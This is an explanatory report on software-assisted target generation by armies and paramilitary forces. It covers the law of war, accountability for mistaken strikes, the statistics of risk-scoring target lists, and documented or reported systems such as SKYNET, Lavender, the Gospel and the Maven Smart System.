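# Automated Target Generation in Military and Paramilitary Operations, and Who Answers for It

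## What is automated target generation, and what counts as a paramilitary force?

Automated target generation is the use of software to propose targets, such as people, buildings or vehicles, before anyone decides to strike. The software draws on surveillance and intelligence data, which can include satellite images, drone video, phone records and social media posts. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces software that helps people make decisions back to the 1970s. Early versions ran on rules that engineers wrote by hand. Developers now train the software on large volumes of data instead, so that it can pick out a vehicle in a picture or a pattern in a set of phone calls.

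Several armies use such software to find targets. Meanwhile, militias, police units, security contractors and covert services have acquired drones that let them attack from a distance. Any claim that software also picks their targets needs separate evidence.

### One strike, from order to aftermath

On 28 January 2024 an attack on a US base in Jordan killed three American service members. The United States blamed Iranian-backed militias, and on 2 February its aircraft struck more than 85 targets at seven facilities in Iraq and Syria. A US strike that night killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, in al-Qaim, an Iraqi town near the Syrian border. His brother told Airwars, a British group that records civilian deaths in war, that the strike hit a parked car a few metres from where Abdul-Rahman stood (*The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?*, 2026).

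Later that month, Schuyler Moore told Bloomberg how the US had found its targets. She was chief technology officer of US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East. Bloomberg's *US Used AI to Help Find Middle East Targets for Airstrikes* reported that machine learning had helped narrow down the targets.

The targeting cycle, commonly called the "kill chain", runs from finding a target to assessing the damage. Armies divide it differently. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) has six phases, much like those in the American manual, and the February strikes fit them reasonably well.

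The commander first sets objectives. In this case, the objective came from the White House, which wanted to respond to the Jordan attack by striking Iran's Revolutionary Guards and the militias they support.

The next phase is target development, which includes target generation. Staff locate things of interest, add them to a candidate list and build a file on each that records what it is, where it is and what it does for the enemy. A board of operations, intelligence and legal staff then validates the candidates. Anything that law or policy protects goes on a no-strike list. Moore's algorithms were used early in this phase to search satellite images and other data for possible threats such as rocket launchers. She said US forces did not use them to verify targets. The algorithms came out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017.

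In the third phase, staff match each target to a weapon and estimate the harm to civilians nearby. CENTCOM tested a recommendation engine in exercises in late 2023, and Moore said such systems "frequently fell short" of people at proposing an order of attack or a weapon. In the fourth phase, the commander approves a ranked list, which counts as an order to engage. Software can do some of the ranking, and did so in this year's war between the United States and Iran, according to a commentary in War on the Rocks, but a person still formally gives the approval.

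Then crews plan the mission and fly it. In al-Qaim and elsewhere they used more than 125 precision munitions in about half an hour. Airwars's record of the incident also cites an unnamed American official who mentioned a small number of "dynamic" targets, which appeared only as the mission began. Staff have to develop and validate such targets while the operation is under way.

In assessment, the last phase of the cycle, the force checks whether the strike had the effect the commander wanted and whom else it hurt. Software is now used in this phase too, according to *Deciding under algorithms* (2026), an article on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross. For al-Qaim, the public assessment was slow and gave few details. In a December 2024 report, the US-led coalition admitted two civilian deaths but, as Airwars points out, did not say whether they occurred in Iraq or Syria.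 In a later review, the Pentagon accepted one civilian death, and Airwars identified the victim as al-Rawi.

It is not known whether software played any part in the strike that killed al-Rawi. CENTCOM first told Airwars that there was "no indication" of AI at any point in the targeting process, then said that it had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described. The first answer is weak evidence, because in the hundreds of American civilian harm assessments that Airwars has reviewed, investigators did not examine the technology used to choose the target. Sources also disagree about al-Rawi's status. Most call him a civilian, but one lists him among the dead of a militia brigade.

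### Where target generation begins and ends

People often confuse object recognition with target generation. Recognising an object means labelling what an image shows, such as a truck, a launcher or a person. Generating a target means proposing a particular truck or person as a candidate for attack. Going from label to target takes much more inference for a truck or a person than for a rocket launcher, which has hardly any civilian use.

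Both jobs appear in Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, which describes a fictional strike based on real kinds of technology. A drone's vision software picks out trucks, crates and "military-aged males" at a disused community centre. A different program has already used phone records, social media contacts and movements to give a man named Christo a risk score of seven out of ten. It classifies everyone who scores seven or more as a member of the enemy army. An analyst has three minutes to confirm or reject the rating.

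Christo's score comes from a decision support system, which is software that proposes, ranks or describes options while a person formally decides. This broad category includes systems that process intelligence and systems that nominate targets. Wood and colleagues separate the two because a criticism of one often doesn't apply to the other. For example, a program that mistranslates a text message misleads an analyst, who may still catch the mistake from other evidence, while a program that wrongly nominates Christo proposes him for attack.

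An autonomous weapon goes further by selecting and attacking targets without human action once someone has activated it. According to ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the weapon applies force when its sensors pick up heat, shape, speed or a radar signature that fits a general profile of a target. The user therefore cannot know in advance exactly what it will hit, or when. A landmine meets this definition, so an autonomous weapon need not use AI.

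Governments have been working towards similar wording in a UN expert group that meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its draft, CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening. A weapon still meets the definition if a person sets the category of target in advance, the chair explained, according to a UN transcript. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to another UN transcript.

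Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, distinguish the two technologies by where they are used in the targeting cycle. Autonomous weapons act only once the mission is under way, while decision support systems are used across several phases. A misidentification by an autonomous weapon may kill someone at once, whereas one by a decision support system causes harm only when a person acts on it. Blanchard and Bruun concede that the distinction can blur in practice. An officer who approves whatever appears on the screen, for example, adds very little to the system's output.

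The War on the Rocks commentary draws a sharper contrast, arguing that earlier weapons carried out a human decision, whereas AI in targeting makes the decision itself. This claim is too strong for what Moore described in 2024, a search tool with a human check after every step. It fits better where the software ranks the options and the officer has only seconds to review them.

Weapon guidance starts after somebody has chosen the target. A fire-and-forget missile steers itself to the tank that a gunner picked, and some drones can stay on target during their final approach if the radio link fails. The ICRC does not consider "locking on" to a pre-defined target enough to make a weapon autonomous.

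Many of the drones now in use do not need automated target generation. A pilot wearing goggles watches the video from a small drone's camera, finds and chooses a person to attack, and flies an explosive charge into them by hand. The pilot may have been sent there because of a list drawn up by software, but nobody could tell that from the drone.

### Forces outside the regular army

A paramilitary force is an organised armed force outside the regular army. The term covers bodies with very different relations to the state.

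Militias are the most familiar kind of paramilitary force. Iraq's Popular Mobilisation Forces, which lost fighters in the al-Qaim strikes, are Iranian-backed groups that helped defeat Islamic State and that Iraq partly absorbed into the state about a decade ago. Sudan's Rapid Support Forces, another militia, are now at war with the Sudanese army. An armed police task force belongs to the government but has a policing mandate, like the unit that Haiti's government set up in 2025 to attack gangs with explosive drones. A contractor unit fights for pay under a company's management, as Russia's Wagner Group did in Syria, Ukraine and several African countries. The armed branch of an intelligence service, such as the CIA's Special Activities Center, usually works in secret.

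These kinds overlap. A militia can draw state salaries and still take orders from its own leaders, and a police unit can hire contractors to fly its drones. When tracing responsibility for a bad strike, it helps to know who commands the force, who pays it and who could punish its members. NATO doctrine calls for a legal adviser in the targeting process and formal records of decisions and the advice behind them, but a paramilitary force may have neither.

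### Three grades of evidence

This report sorts claims that software chose a target by the strength of their evidence. A use is *documented* if official or leaked documents, or statements on the record, establish it. It is *reported* if the evidence comes from journalists' sources, as did the first detailed account of Lavender, an Israeli system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. It is *not shown* if a force is known to use drones but no public evidence shows that software chose the targets, as with the Rapid Support Forces' drone attacks.

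The grade applies to a particular claim. Moore's interview documents that US forces used software to find targets for the February 2024 strikes as a group, but not that software found the target of the al-Qaim strike that killed al-Rawi. CENTCOM says it cannot tell whether software found that target.

A drone campaign, however large or precise, is not by itself evidence that software chose the targets, because informers, intercepted calls and a pilot with a camera can produce the same strikes. An investigator who wrongly assumes an algorithm was used will look for a developer and a dataset instead of a commander with a list of names. However, "not shown" doesn't mean "disproved". The grades partly measure how much a force reveals, so a secretive force can stay in the lowest grade for years whatever software it uses.

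### The law on choosing whom to attack

International humanitarian law, also called the law of war, governs conduct in armed conflict and binds organised armed groups as well as states. ICRC's *Artificial intelligence in military domain* confirms that the law applies to AI as it does to every other means of warfare. Three of its principles apply to every target.

Distinction means that attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives. Civilians are protected from attack except while they take a direct part in hostilities. When there is doubt, NATO's doctrine presumes that an object normally in civilian use is not contributing to military action. The United States entered a reservation in 2021 on the ground that customary law contains no such presumption, but the Pentagon moved closer to NATO's position when it revised its law-of-war manual in 2023. How an army treats doubt matters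 when its targeting software outputs a probability.

The principle of proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian losses the attacker expects are excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. A strike can therefore kill a bystander and still be lawful. The duty to take precautions requires the attacker to do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, and call off the attack if the target turns out not to be military.

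NATO's doctrine is explicit that calling something a "target" does not make it lawful to attack. In al-Qaim, local people told Reuters that armed groups stored large amounts of weapons in a residential area, while the Popular Mobilisation Forces said that strikes killed five people at one of their hospitals. The label "militia site" would fit both the depot and the hospital, yet medical staff and facilities have special protection in war even when they belong to an armed force. The law makes people responsible for telling the two apart. The ICRC said in a submission to the UN that the duty to comply with the law falls on the people who use a system, not on the system itself.

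Outside armed conflict, human rights law sets a much stricter standard. The UN's Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms by Law Enforcement Officials (1990) allow officers to kill intentionally only when strictly unavoidable to protect life. A soldier in war may shoot a sleeping enemy combatant, but a police officer may not kill a sleeping gang member, however reliable the file on him. For a police task force with armed drones, whether the violence it faces amounts to an armed conflict can therefore determine whether it may use a list of suspected members to plan attacks or only arrests.

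### What accountability consists of

Accountability for a wrong strike is the duty to explain the decision, bear legal consequences for it and repair the harm. A state can meet one of these obligations and fail the others, so each is best considered separately.

An explanation covers who chose the target, on what information, and where the error came in. The American review of a mistaken strike in Kabul in 2021 shows that it is possible to give one. According to the War on the Rocks commentary, the review reconstructed what the analysts had seen and assumed. Al-Rawi's family received a letter of condolence in the name of the Department of Defense, dated 29 January 2025 and signed by the Air Force's chief of staff, but it did not describe the circumstances of the strike.

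A person can face legal consequences through discipline or prosecution, and a state can also be held legally responsible. Both require a breach of the law, and an honest mistake made after proper checks may not be a breach. Some lawyers and philosophers fear a "responsibility gap", in which a machine contributes to a wrong and no person can fairly be held responsible for it. The letter to the family did not mention any procedure that might follow.

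Repair means compensation, medical help, rebuilding or a public apology, and a state can offer it without admitting a breach. The Iraqi Red Crescent offered the family 250,000 dinars, about £141, towards the damage to their house. The brother says the family received no payment from the US military, and CENTCOM declined to comment.

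## How does software turn surveillance data into a list of targets?

Software builds a target list in several steps, and a mistake in one step carries over into the next. To explain a mistaken strike, an investigator has to find the step where the wrong name or building entered the list.

### From raw data to candidates

The first step is to collect data, much of which comes from companies that gathered it for other reasons, such as billing. Phone companies' records show which phones called each other and through which mast. These records locate a handset but don't identify who was holding it.

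Software then combines the sources, a step known as fusion. It can match a SIM card to its registered owner, and the owner to an address and a face on a camera. Palantir, an American software company, sells a platform called MetaConstellation that combines satellite, radar, acoustic and ship-tracking data with social media posts. Palantir says the platform also alerts staff whenever the data meet a rule they have set, a claim Wood and colleagues relay with some caution. The policing platform in China's Xinjiang region fuses data on residents in a similar way. Fusion goes wrong when it merges two people's records. If a man borrows his cousin's phone for a month, his journeys are added to the cousin's file, and every later step treats them as the cousin's.

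The software looks for objects in images. Developers train a neural network on labelled pictures until it can draw a box around a truck and estimate the probability that it is one. Armies also use anomaly detection, which compares new images with old ones and marks what has changed. In the fictional strike that Airwars describes, algorithms flag twelve sites in a month this way, including the disused community centre, where unmarked trucks come and go. Change alone reveals little about purpose, since an aid convoy can look much like a military supply convoy from above.

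Repeated observation produces a pattern of life, a record of the routine of a person or place. Analysts use it to infer who a person is or what a place is used for. A phone that spends every night at one address probably belongs to someone who lives there. Inferences about a place's use are less reliable, because a building that thirty men enter before dawn may be a barracks or a mosque.

### Scoring people by resemblance

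Membership of an armed group isn't visible on camera, so to find members, software scores people by how closely they resemble those an intelligence service already knows or believes to be members.

Developers start with a set of known members and a sample of everybody else. They describe each person with a row of numbers, called features, such as calls per day, nights away from home and number of contacts already under suspicion. The crudest method averages the known members' features and measures how far everyone else's are from that average. A more elaborate method, the random forest, combines many decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "Does this phone connect to more than ten masts a week?", that an algorithm has fitted to a random portion of the data. A person's score is roughly the share of trees that classify them as a member.

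A person's contacts can strongly affect their risk score. Christo, who has a score of seven in Airwars's story, has phoned members of the enemy army six times in two weeks, and about 30% of his Facebook connections belong to it. The only pharmacist in a garrison town could have similar numbers just through work.

Scores become a list when someone sets a threshold, such as the seven in Christo's case. Everyone at or above it goes on the list, and the software can then rank them by score or by estimated military value so that staff start at the top. Israel's Lavender reportedly scored people in Gaza along these lines. A score of seven out of ten means a 70% chance that the person is a member only if developers have checked past scores against people's actual status and found that seven in ten people with that score were members.

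### What a language model adds

A large language model is a program, trained on huge amounts of text, that writes text in response to a request. Wood and colleagues report that vendors advertise such models for briefings and draft reports. Palantir claims that users of MetaConstellation can query its data in plain English. After a person or an older kind of software had found a target, a model could search thousands of intercepts for a nickname, condense a file to a page and draft the recommendation to strike.

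A language model's errors can be harder to spot than a wrong box around a truck in an image, because they come as fluent prose. The model may add a detail that appears in no source, or leave out the one report that cast doubt on the target. If staff file its summary as a report, the next summary may count the same claim twice.

Translation is another weak point, especially for dialects. In Airwars's story, the software translates an intercepted text message as "launching soon", which sets off an emergency procedure. The analyst can't read the dialect, and the duty translator is away. Someone opening a shop might have sent the same words. The story illustrates how such a mistake could happen, but Airwars doesn't give figures for how often it does.

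People can also blame a language model too readily. On 28 February 2026, American forces hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed between 175 and 180 people, most of them girls aged seven to twelve. Much of the coverage focused on language models, including Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Baker (2026) argued in *AI got the blame for the Iran school bombing* that language models had nothing to do with the targeting and that people's choices over many years led to the strike.

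### Signature strikes

The CIA was killing people based on their behaviour long before armies had language models. According to ProPublica, the first public sign came in February 2008, when the New York Times reported a new understanding between the United States and Pakistan. Under it, American operators no longer had to confirm a militant leader's identity before attacking, and could strike convoys that had certain characteristics. emptywheel's *“Pattern of Life” Drone Strikes* (2010) quotes a Los Angeles Times report which revealed that the CIA had secret permission to use pattern-of-life analysis to attack suspects whose names it did not know. PBS reported that President Obama expanded the practice in Yemen in 2012.

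These attacks became known as signature strikes, a "signature" being a characteristic or activity that the attacker associates with militants. The strikes are reported, but any role for software in choosing the targets is unproven, since analysts watching drone video could have matched people to a signature by eye. The strikes still followed the logic of a scoring system, because someone drew up a profile of militant behaviour and treated a match as sufficient grounds to attack.

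Nobody outside the government can tell how often the profile was right. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, in *New Article on the Legality of Signature Strikes* (Opinio Juris, 2012), cites a Reuters count of 500 "militants" killed by drones between 2008 and 2010, only 8% of whom were top-tier or mid-to-high-level figures. Reason's *Reports* summarises classified documents, reviewed by NBC News, that list about a quarter of the people killed in Pakistan over fourteen months in 2010 and 2011 as "other militants", the label for people whose affiliation the CIA could not determine.

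Neither number is an error rate, because a low-ranking fighter can be a lawful target and a person of unknown affiliation may have been a fighter. But an agency that couldn't tell which group a dead man belonged to also couldn't measure how often its signatures were wrong.

Some State Department officials worried that the standards gave the CIA too much leeway, PBS noted. According to UCLA, Heller also pointed out that no international standard sets how certain an attacker must be about a person it cannot name, and that the government kept both the signatures and its evidence secret. Obama announced tighter rules in 2013, but the campaign group Reprieve cites media reports that he secretly let signature strikes continue in Pakistan.

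### SKYNET

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the United States, tried to automate the search for suspicious behaviour. Its SKYNET programme became public when The Intercept (2015) published slides leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The main deck, NSA's *SKYNET* (2012), concerns couriers for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. The analysts started with a handful of phones they believed belonged to couriers and wanted to find others that "behave similarly".

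The NSA's SKYNET program used call records from large Pakistani phone companies to scan about 55 million phone identities, computing 80 features for each. The Intercept's second *SKYNET* deck (2015) lists suspicious behaviours such as overnight trips, visits to airports, frequent swapping of SIM cards or handsets, and using a phone only to receive calls. Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) also lists social media activity as an input, but neither deck does.

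The analysts had seven phones known to belong to couriers. They held one back, trained the software on the other six and 100,000 random Pakistani phones, whose owners they assumed to be innocent, and checked how well the held-back phone scored. They repeated this for each of the other six. When they set the threshold to catch half the couriers, the better version of the averaging method wrongly flagged 20% of ordinary phones. A random forest cut that to 0.18%.

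To get more examples, the analysts searched intelligence reports for the word "courier" and kept the mobile numbers that had "interesting" travel patterns. Adding these brought the false positive rate down to 0.008%. Both of the random forest's false positive rates hold only "if we're allowed to miss half of" the couriers, as the analysts put it.

Patrick Ball, a statistician at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, told SC Magazine that the random forest was a good algorithm, but that the training data were insufficient and unrepresentative and the validation was inadequate. Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* quotes him more harshly, saying the assessment would be worthless if the NSA had tested the model on the records it trained on. The slides describe holding each phone back from training, so this criticism doesn't seem to apply to the seven couriers.

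The objection that seven couriers are too few to test on is harder to answer. If the software found four of the seven, a standard 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate would run from about 18% to 90%. The seven phones may also have been unusually alike, for instance because their owners worked for the same leaders. If so, finding the seventh after studying the other six would be easier than finding a courier in another network.

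The analysts were also encouraged that 21 of the 500 highest-scoring phones in the full data were already under surveillance, when fewer than one would be expected by chance. That is some evidence that the software found phones of interest to the NSA, but it doesn't show that the phones belonged to couriers. According to The Intercept, the visible names included members of Pakistan's own spy agency and somebody described only as a "Sikh Extremist".

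The highest-scoring phone among those that travelled between Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, who had interviewed Osama bin Laden. The slide lists him as a member of al-Qaeda, which he denies. He already had a watch-list number, so the suspicion seems to predate SKYNET. A reporter who covers al-Qaeda has to meet its members, so his travel and calls may well have resembled a courier's, and the match is not evidence that he worked for the group.

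The slides do not show that SKYNET's output led to any strike. They describe the results as preliminary, and the second deck includes a "human in the loop" who evaluates and prioritises them. The NSA declined to tell The Intercept how it used the information. Michael Hayden, a former director of the agency, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", meaning data about calls rather than their content, but he was not describing this programme. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* considered it unlikely that SKYNET chose targets alone, and more likely that officials used such tools as one source among several. An agency hunting al-Qaeda's leaders also has a reason to follow a courier instead of killing him, as the CIA did to find bin Laden.

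### Why a small error rate can spoil a list

At a false positive rate of 0.18%, software screening 55 million phones would wrongly flag about 99,000 of them. Even at 0.008%, it would wrongly flag about 4,400. How much these errors degrade a target list depends on how many real targets there are to find.

Call the share of real members in the population *p*, the base rate. The software flags a share *s* of the members, its detection rate, and a share *f* of everyone else, its false positive rate. In a population of *N* people there are *p·N* members, so the list contains *p·s·N* correct names. The other (1−*p*)·*N* people contribute (1−*p*)·*f·N* wrong ones. Dividing the correct names by all the names, *N* cancels out:

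**share of the list that is right = p·s / (p·s + (1−p)·f)**

In a territory with 1,000,000 adults, 2% of whom belong to an armed group, software that flags 90% of members (*s*) and 1% of non-members (*f*) finds 18,000 of the 20,000 members. It also flags 9,800 of the 980,000 non-members, so 35% of the 27,800 names on the list are wrong. If only 0.2% of the adults are members, the software finds 1,800 of them and wrongly flags 9,980 other people, so 85% of the list is wrong.

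An official could truthfully say that the software classifies about 99% of adults correctly in both cases, but nearly all of those correct classifications are of people it left off the list. To reduce the share of wrong names to 10% in the second case, with the same detection rate, developers would have to cut the false positive rate from 1% to 0.02%.

Nobody knows how many of SKYNET's 55 million phones belonged to couriers. If 1,000 did, the better model would have found 500 of them and wrongly flagged about 4,400 other phones, so roughly 90% of its list would have been wrong. Analysts might tolerate that error rate when deciding which phones to examine next, but it would be indefensible in a list of people to kill.

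An army can raise the base rate by searching a narrower group, such as phones that repeatedly turn up near rocket launch sites. But innocent people in that group also look more like members, so the false positive rate tends to rise too. Similarly, the NSA analysts' averaging method did "much worse" when they compared the couriers' phones with phones that had never left Pakistan and Afghanistan. An error rate from one test population is therefore a poor substitute for measuring accuracy in the field.

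### What happens when a commander wants more targets

Lowering the threshold is the quickest way to get a longer list from the same data. The table shows what effect this might have in the territory with 2% members. The middle row is the example above, and the other two use invented but plausible rates.

| Threshold | Detection rate | False positive rate | Correct names | Wrong names | Share of list wrong |
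|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50% | 0.1% | 10,000 | 980 | 9% |
| Middle | 90% | 1% | 18,000 | 9,800 | 35% |
| Low | 95% | 3% | 19,000 | 29,400 | 61% |

Going from the middle threshold to the low one adds 20,600 people, of whom 1,000 are members and about 95% are not. Most members are already on the list at the middle threshold, so the new names have to come from the remaining 2,000 members and 970,200 other people, a base rate of about 0.2%.

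With a high threshold, the software misses half the members, some of whom may go on to attack. Ranking helps for a while, because staff who start at the top review the strongest candidates first. But a unit that must produce a fixed number of targets each day will eventually reach the weak ones, even if nobody lowers the threshold.

### Who counts as a member

These calculations assume that someone knows who the members are. Developers measure detection and false positive rates against labels, so they cannot tell from either rate whether the labels are wrong.

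Suppose the army in the example labels everyone on the armed group's payroll as a member, and 5,000 of the 20,000 are clerks and other employees whom the law protects from attack. The software also finds 90% of them, so 4,500 of the 18,000 names counted as correct are people the army may not attack. With the 9,800 false positives included, 51% of the list is wrong. Tests would still show a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%.

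The law often allows fewer people to be targeted than an analyst would count as members of a group. Being a "terrorist" or part of a suspect network is not enough to make someone targetable, as Just Security points out, because direct participation in hostilities depends largely on what a person does. Software that scores people by their contacts can replace that test of conduct with one of association. Heller's analysis of signature strikes likewise excluded recruitment, propaganda, financing and giving fighters food or lodging as grounds for targeting.

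SKYNET's extra training examples had weak labels too. A phone number can appear in a report that contains the word "courier" because it belongs to the courier's landlord. The analysts also built their own expectations into the examples by keeping only numbers with "interesting" travel patterns, which may partly explain the lower false positive rate. The extra examples made the results somewhat worse on another of the NSA's measures, how high the known couriers ranked.

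Even accurate labels can mislead if they come mostly from one place. *Machine Learning, Biased Models, and Finding the Truth* (Shein, 2018) describes a talk in which Ball demonstrated this with drug crime in Oakland, California. A health survey put the heaviest drug use near the university, but a policing algorithm that relied on arrest data predicted crime where police were already making arrests. An army has the same problem if it watches one district more closely than the rest. It will know of more members there, and its software will find more people there who resemble them. If the army then records everyone it kills in that district as a member, developers may train the next version of the software on those records.

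## Which armies generate targets by software, and on what scale?

Israel, the United States and Ukraine have said on the record that software helps them find targets. There is much less evidence for other armies. The published figures are not directly comparable, because some are counts of names in a database, some of targets that staff have worked through, and others of targets that aircraft have hit.

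### Israel

Israel's air force ran out of targets in Gaza during the 2014 war. To prevent this from happening again, the army's intelligence directorate set up a targets division in 2019 and staffed it with hundreds of officers and soldiers. One of the division's tools, the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), searches surveillance data for things the enemy appears to use, such as command posts, rocket launchers and the homes of suspected fighters. It recommends these to an analyst, who decides whether to pass them on. According to The Conversation, the Israeli magazine +972 reported in 2023 that the Gospel generates targets "almost automatically".

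The best-known figure comes from Aviv Kohavi, who commanded the Israeli army until 2023. He said that the targets division produced 50 targets a year before the war of May 2021 and 100 a day during it, half of which the army attacked. Arab News and Tech Brew's *The automated war machine goes into hyperdrive* repeat the comparison, but it probably overstates what the software did. A lecturer told NPR that about 20 officers used to find 50 to 100 targets in 300 days, and that the Gospel software found 200 in 10 to 12 days, which is at most 20 a day. Kohavi was describing the whole division, so its officers may have found the other 80 a day by other means.

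In early November 2023, 27 days into the war, the Israeli army announced that its targeting division had identified more than 12,000 targets in Gaza, or about 440 a day. That figure covers all the division's targets, and nobody outside the army knows how many began as a recommendation from the Gospel. By mid-December, the army said it had struck more than 22,000 targets.

Part of the growth seems to have come from the army widening its criteria for whom to bomb. An official who had worked on earlier operations in Gaza told the Guardian that the army had not previously bombed the homes of junior Hamas members, and that he believed it now attacked suspected operatives' homes whatever their rank. If he is right, the old figure of 50 targets a year and the new one of hundreds a day aren't directly comparable, because the new one includes a kind of target the army used to exclude. Software made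 the longer list practical, but people had to decide to include junior members.

Lavender proposes people as targets, whereas the Gospel mostly proposes places. Most of what is publicly known about Lavender comes from six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke to +972 and its sister publication Local Call in 2024. They said that at one point it listed as many as 37,000 Palestinian men whom it linked to Hamas or to Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. According to Fortune (2024), +972 also shared the officers' accounts with the Guardian, so the two outlets' stories do not corroborate each other. The 37,000 names are better understood as candidates than as a "kill list", as Democracy Now! calls them, because the figure does not show how many men the army approved for attack or how many it killed.

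According to The Conversation's summary of the +972 report, "Where's Daddy?" monitors only men whom Lavender has already identified and alerts the army when one of them returns home, often to his family. This gives the army a place and time to bomb him, which Lavender's output doesn't include.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects much of this. It denied to the Guardian that it uses AI to identify terrorist operatives or predict who is one, and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) presents this reply alongside the press accounts.

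The army's statement contradicts the officers about prediction but not about confirmed operatives, since a target-generating system by definition produces candidates that nobody has confirmed yet. The dispute is over whether Lavender rates men whom no analyst had already named. The army could settle it by publishing a sample of the output, but it has not. The army does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale, as Opinio Juris points out. The officers and the army also disagree about the checking that follows, which one officer said took him about 20 seconds per name.

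Israel's use of the Gospel is therefore documented, and so is the existence of Lavender, because a later statement, IDF (2024), names both as tools that the army uses. Lavender's ratings, the 37,000 names and "Where's Daddy?" have been reported but not documented.

Leaked army documents that the newspaper Haaretz obtained in 2026 describe a system that has had less attention, Server in the Sky, which runs on computers inside Israel's Hermes drones. It detects and classifies targets as the drone films them and decides whether to send the information to a command centre, the air force or troops on the ground. When one drone loses sight of a target, the software can hand the tracking to another. Haaretz reported that Israel used it extensively over Gaza and later over Iran. Another Israeli program, Fire Factory, plans strikes but does not generate targets. Only after someone has accepted a target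 does it calculate bomb loads, assign aircraft and propose a schedule.

### The United States

American drones were filming more footage than anyone could watch when Robert Work, then deputy defence secretary, approved Project Maven in April 2017. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the project, had arranged a demonstration in which a model put a white dot on the screen whenever a certain object appeared. A start-up had trained the model for $120,000, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of a book on the project by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson. Manson said in Texas Public Radio's *The secret campaign within the Pentagon to bring AI into combat* (2026) that some of the early technology had first learned to recognise wedding cakes, bridal veils and grooms' suits.

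At this stage Maven labelled objects and did not propose targets, and people at the Pentagon said publicly that it had nothing to do with targeting. Manson disputes that this was ever the plan. She told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that she could trace an intention to use it for targeting. Cukor wanted a digital map on which an officer could click a white dot, take its coordinates and attack. He had hoped Google would build it. When Google declined to renew its contract after staff protests in 2018, he took the idea to Palantir, whose version became the Maven Smart System.

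The Smart System gathers data feeds on one map. In 2024 CENTCOM's version drew on 179 data sources, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. Vision models put a yellow box around each potential target in satellite or drone images. An officer can select a box, see which aircraft or weapons are near enough, compare them by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack, and watch the result. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that this work used to take eight or nine separate systems, with people moving detections between them by hand.

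People do less in this arrangement than before. The developers Manson spent time with in 2023 and 2024 described a decision cycle with people at six points. Computers were replacing people at three of those points, and at another a person was becoming a supervisor.

The war in Ukraine was the system's first large test. In 2022 the 18th Airborne Corps, a US Army formation, began passing "points of interest" to the Ukrainians. Each gave a potential target's elevation, a time and a slightly imprecise location. On some days the corps sent 70 with Maven's help, and on its busiest day it sent 267. Kraus explains the term as a way to avoid implying that the United States was itself fighting Russia.

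CENTCOM's spokesperson now uses the same phrase about its own war, and told Manson that AI tools generate "points of interest" in operations against Iran. Manson explained to Texas Public Radio that this is military language for everything before a decision to target. The tools supply a location, an elevation and a description. A record with those three things is effectively a proposed target, so American target generation in the Iran war is documented, even though the US military avoids the word "target."

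Which system CENTCOM is using in the war is less certain. It has not said publicly that it is using the Maven Smart System, but Manson told Hendrix that her own reporting had established this. Maven's features and its spread through the armed forces are documented, while the account of its role in Iran rests on reporting.

### Targets struck and targets processed in Iran

The war began on 28 February 2026, and CENTCOM has regularly announced how many targets it has struck. The totals below come from Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) for the first day and 5 March, from DefenseScoop for 11 March, and from Hendrix for 9 April. The daily averages are rough because an announcement can lag behind the bombing.

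| Date | Targets struck since the start | Average per day since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| End of first 24 hours | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 5 March | over 2,000 | about 250 |
| 11 March | over 5,500 | about 580 |
| 9 April | over 12,000 | about 220 |

The most quoted figure is the thousand strikes on the first day, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase on what was possible before the Maven Smart System. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads CENTCOM, described the opening assault as nearly "double the scale" of the "shock and awe" attack on Iraq in 2003. If he was comparing numbers of targets, planners in 2003 managed about half as many without Maven, so the tenfold claim can't be right as a statement about strikes. An air force that chooses when to attack can fill its target list beforehand, so the first-day total shows how many targets were ready, and staff could have spent months preparing them.

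Software that finds targets quickly should matter more once the prepared list is used up and launchers start to move. Manson made a similar point in the podcast episode *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), noting that many of the targets would have been mobile or not chosen in advance. Nobody has published what share of the targets these made up.

According to a summary by AI Directory, Manson's book says that Maven sped up work on potential targets, in some cases from under 100 a day to about 5,000. The 5,000 figure has been linked to the war in Iran, but it can't be a count of strikes there. *AI at war in Iran* (Harding, 2026) puts American strikes in the first 11 days at 5,500, or about 500 a day, and even the first day had only about 1,000.

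According to CSIS, an unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images for the Pentagon, told Manson that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Applied to 100 targets a day, those gains would give 5,000, which may be where the number comes from. If so, it is an estimate of how many targets staff could process in a day, not a count of targets they processed.

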